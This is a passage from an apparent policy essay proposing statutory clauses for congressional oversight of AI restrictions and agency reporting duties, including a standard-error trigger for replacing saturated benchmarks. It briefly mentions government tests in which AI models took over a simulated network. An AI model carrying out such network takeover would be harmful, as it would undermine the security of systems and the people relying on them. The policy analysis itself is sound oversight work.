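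Benchmarks go out of date much sooner. If a law had set its threshold at taking over the simulated network in the British and American tests, one model would have met it in April 2026 and several by late July. The model clause doesn't depend on a benchmark, but a law that lets the government restrict dangerous models might depend on one.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), leaves updating to the executive branch. It directs the agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmarking process but sets no schedule for revising it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order doesn't mention sharing them with Congress.

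Other legislatures have kept more control. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027. The legislature decides whether to adopt them, but it may be too busy to ever do so. The European Union lets the European Commission change the computing threshold in its AI Act unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is faster, but *Chadha* would prevent Congress from giving one chamber such a veto.

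*Chadha* also prevents a committee that learns of a new kind of danger from amending the list of reportable events by its own vote, because changing a legal duty requires a new law. The committee could instead send the agencies a standing request. Section 3092 already requires agency heads to hand over information about intelligence activities when the committees request it. The notice law could extend that duty to AI information and make a request cover future information of the same kind. A court might see such a request as in effect an amendment, but the statute would create the duty, and the committee would only be avoiding the need to ask again.

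A benchmark review can start automatically, without a request. Suppose two models attempt *n* independent tasks and succeed on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

If two models score 95% and 97% on a test of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 percentage points. That is larger than the two-point difference, so the test can no longer be used to determine which model is better. At 40% and 60%, the standard error is 6.9 points and the 20-point difference is probably real. The law could require a review when the two best models both score above 90% and differ by less than two standard errors. The 90% threshold prevents a review when two models happen to be equally capable but the test still has room for better ones. The committees' experts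 would need the classified scores to check whether a review was due.

### When an agency narrows its own duty

An agency that updates the definitions can also use an update to report less. It could raise a threshold because models have improved, which sounds reasonable, and stop reporting advances that would have alarmed legislators a year earlier. It could also shrink its duty to report without changing the text, by secretly reinterpreting a word such as "major". The government expanded its power under section 215 in this way, through a secret interpretation of "relevant".

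The best safeguard is to make the reporting duty easy to widen and slow to narrow. An agency that wants a narrower rule should have to apply it to the past year's notices and show the committees which ones it would have excluded. If the NSA proposed to report only speed-ups of four times or more, the day-0 notice would be on that list. The narrower rule should also lapse unless Congress enacts it, so that the wider duty returns if Congress does nothing.

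These paragraphs would complete the model clause, on the assumption that Congress passed it in 2027:

> (dd) Paragraphs (a) to (cc) do not expire.
>
> (ee) Any power of a federal official to restrict, delay or suspend an AI model or AI research on national-security grounds ends on 30 June 2029, and on 30 June of every second year after that, unless Congress has renewed it by law in the same year. Any restriction in force when the power ends lapses 30 days later. No official may use the power while a certification under paragraph (u) is more than 15 days late.
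>
> (ff) While paragraph (ee) bars officials from using the power, no official may ask a developer informally for the same result, except for one pause of up to 14 days to prevent imminent serious harm.
>
> (gg) The president may renew a restriction under paragraph (l) only twice, unless the restriction protects the identity of a secret intelligence source.
>
> (hh) A covered body may widen what it reports at any time. It may narrow a definition, threshold or benchmark that affects notice no sooner than 90 days after it sends the committees and GAO both versions, its reasons, and a list of the past year's notices that the new version would not have required. The narrower version lapses after one year unless Congress enacts it. Any interpretation that reduces what the body reports counts as a narrower definition.
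>
> (ii) Either intelligence committee may make a standing request for any kind of information about AI capabilities or research. A covered body shall send matching information within 14 days of receiving it, until the committee withdraws the request or the Congress in which it was made ends.
>
> (jj) If the two best models both score above 90% on a benchmark that an agency uses to decide which models to restrict or report, and their scores differ by less than two standard errors, the agency shall tell the committees within 14 days and replace the benchmark within 90 days. Until the agency replaces it, any new model from a developer whose last model crossed the threshold also counts as crossing it.

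Paragraph (ee) has to cover every power, including export controls, because the Commerce Department used one to suspend Anthropic's two models in June 2026. If it covered only a new power, the executive could let that power lapse and use an old one. But a dangerous model might appear while the government can't restrict it. Paragraph (ff) allows 14 days, which might be too short to repair a widely used system, and a president might claim a constitutional power to go further. If a late certification caused the ban, the agency's head could end it by signing the certification. If Congress had let the power lapse, the president would need a new law, and the committees could insist on seeing any missing notices before they voted.
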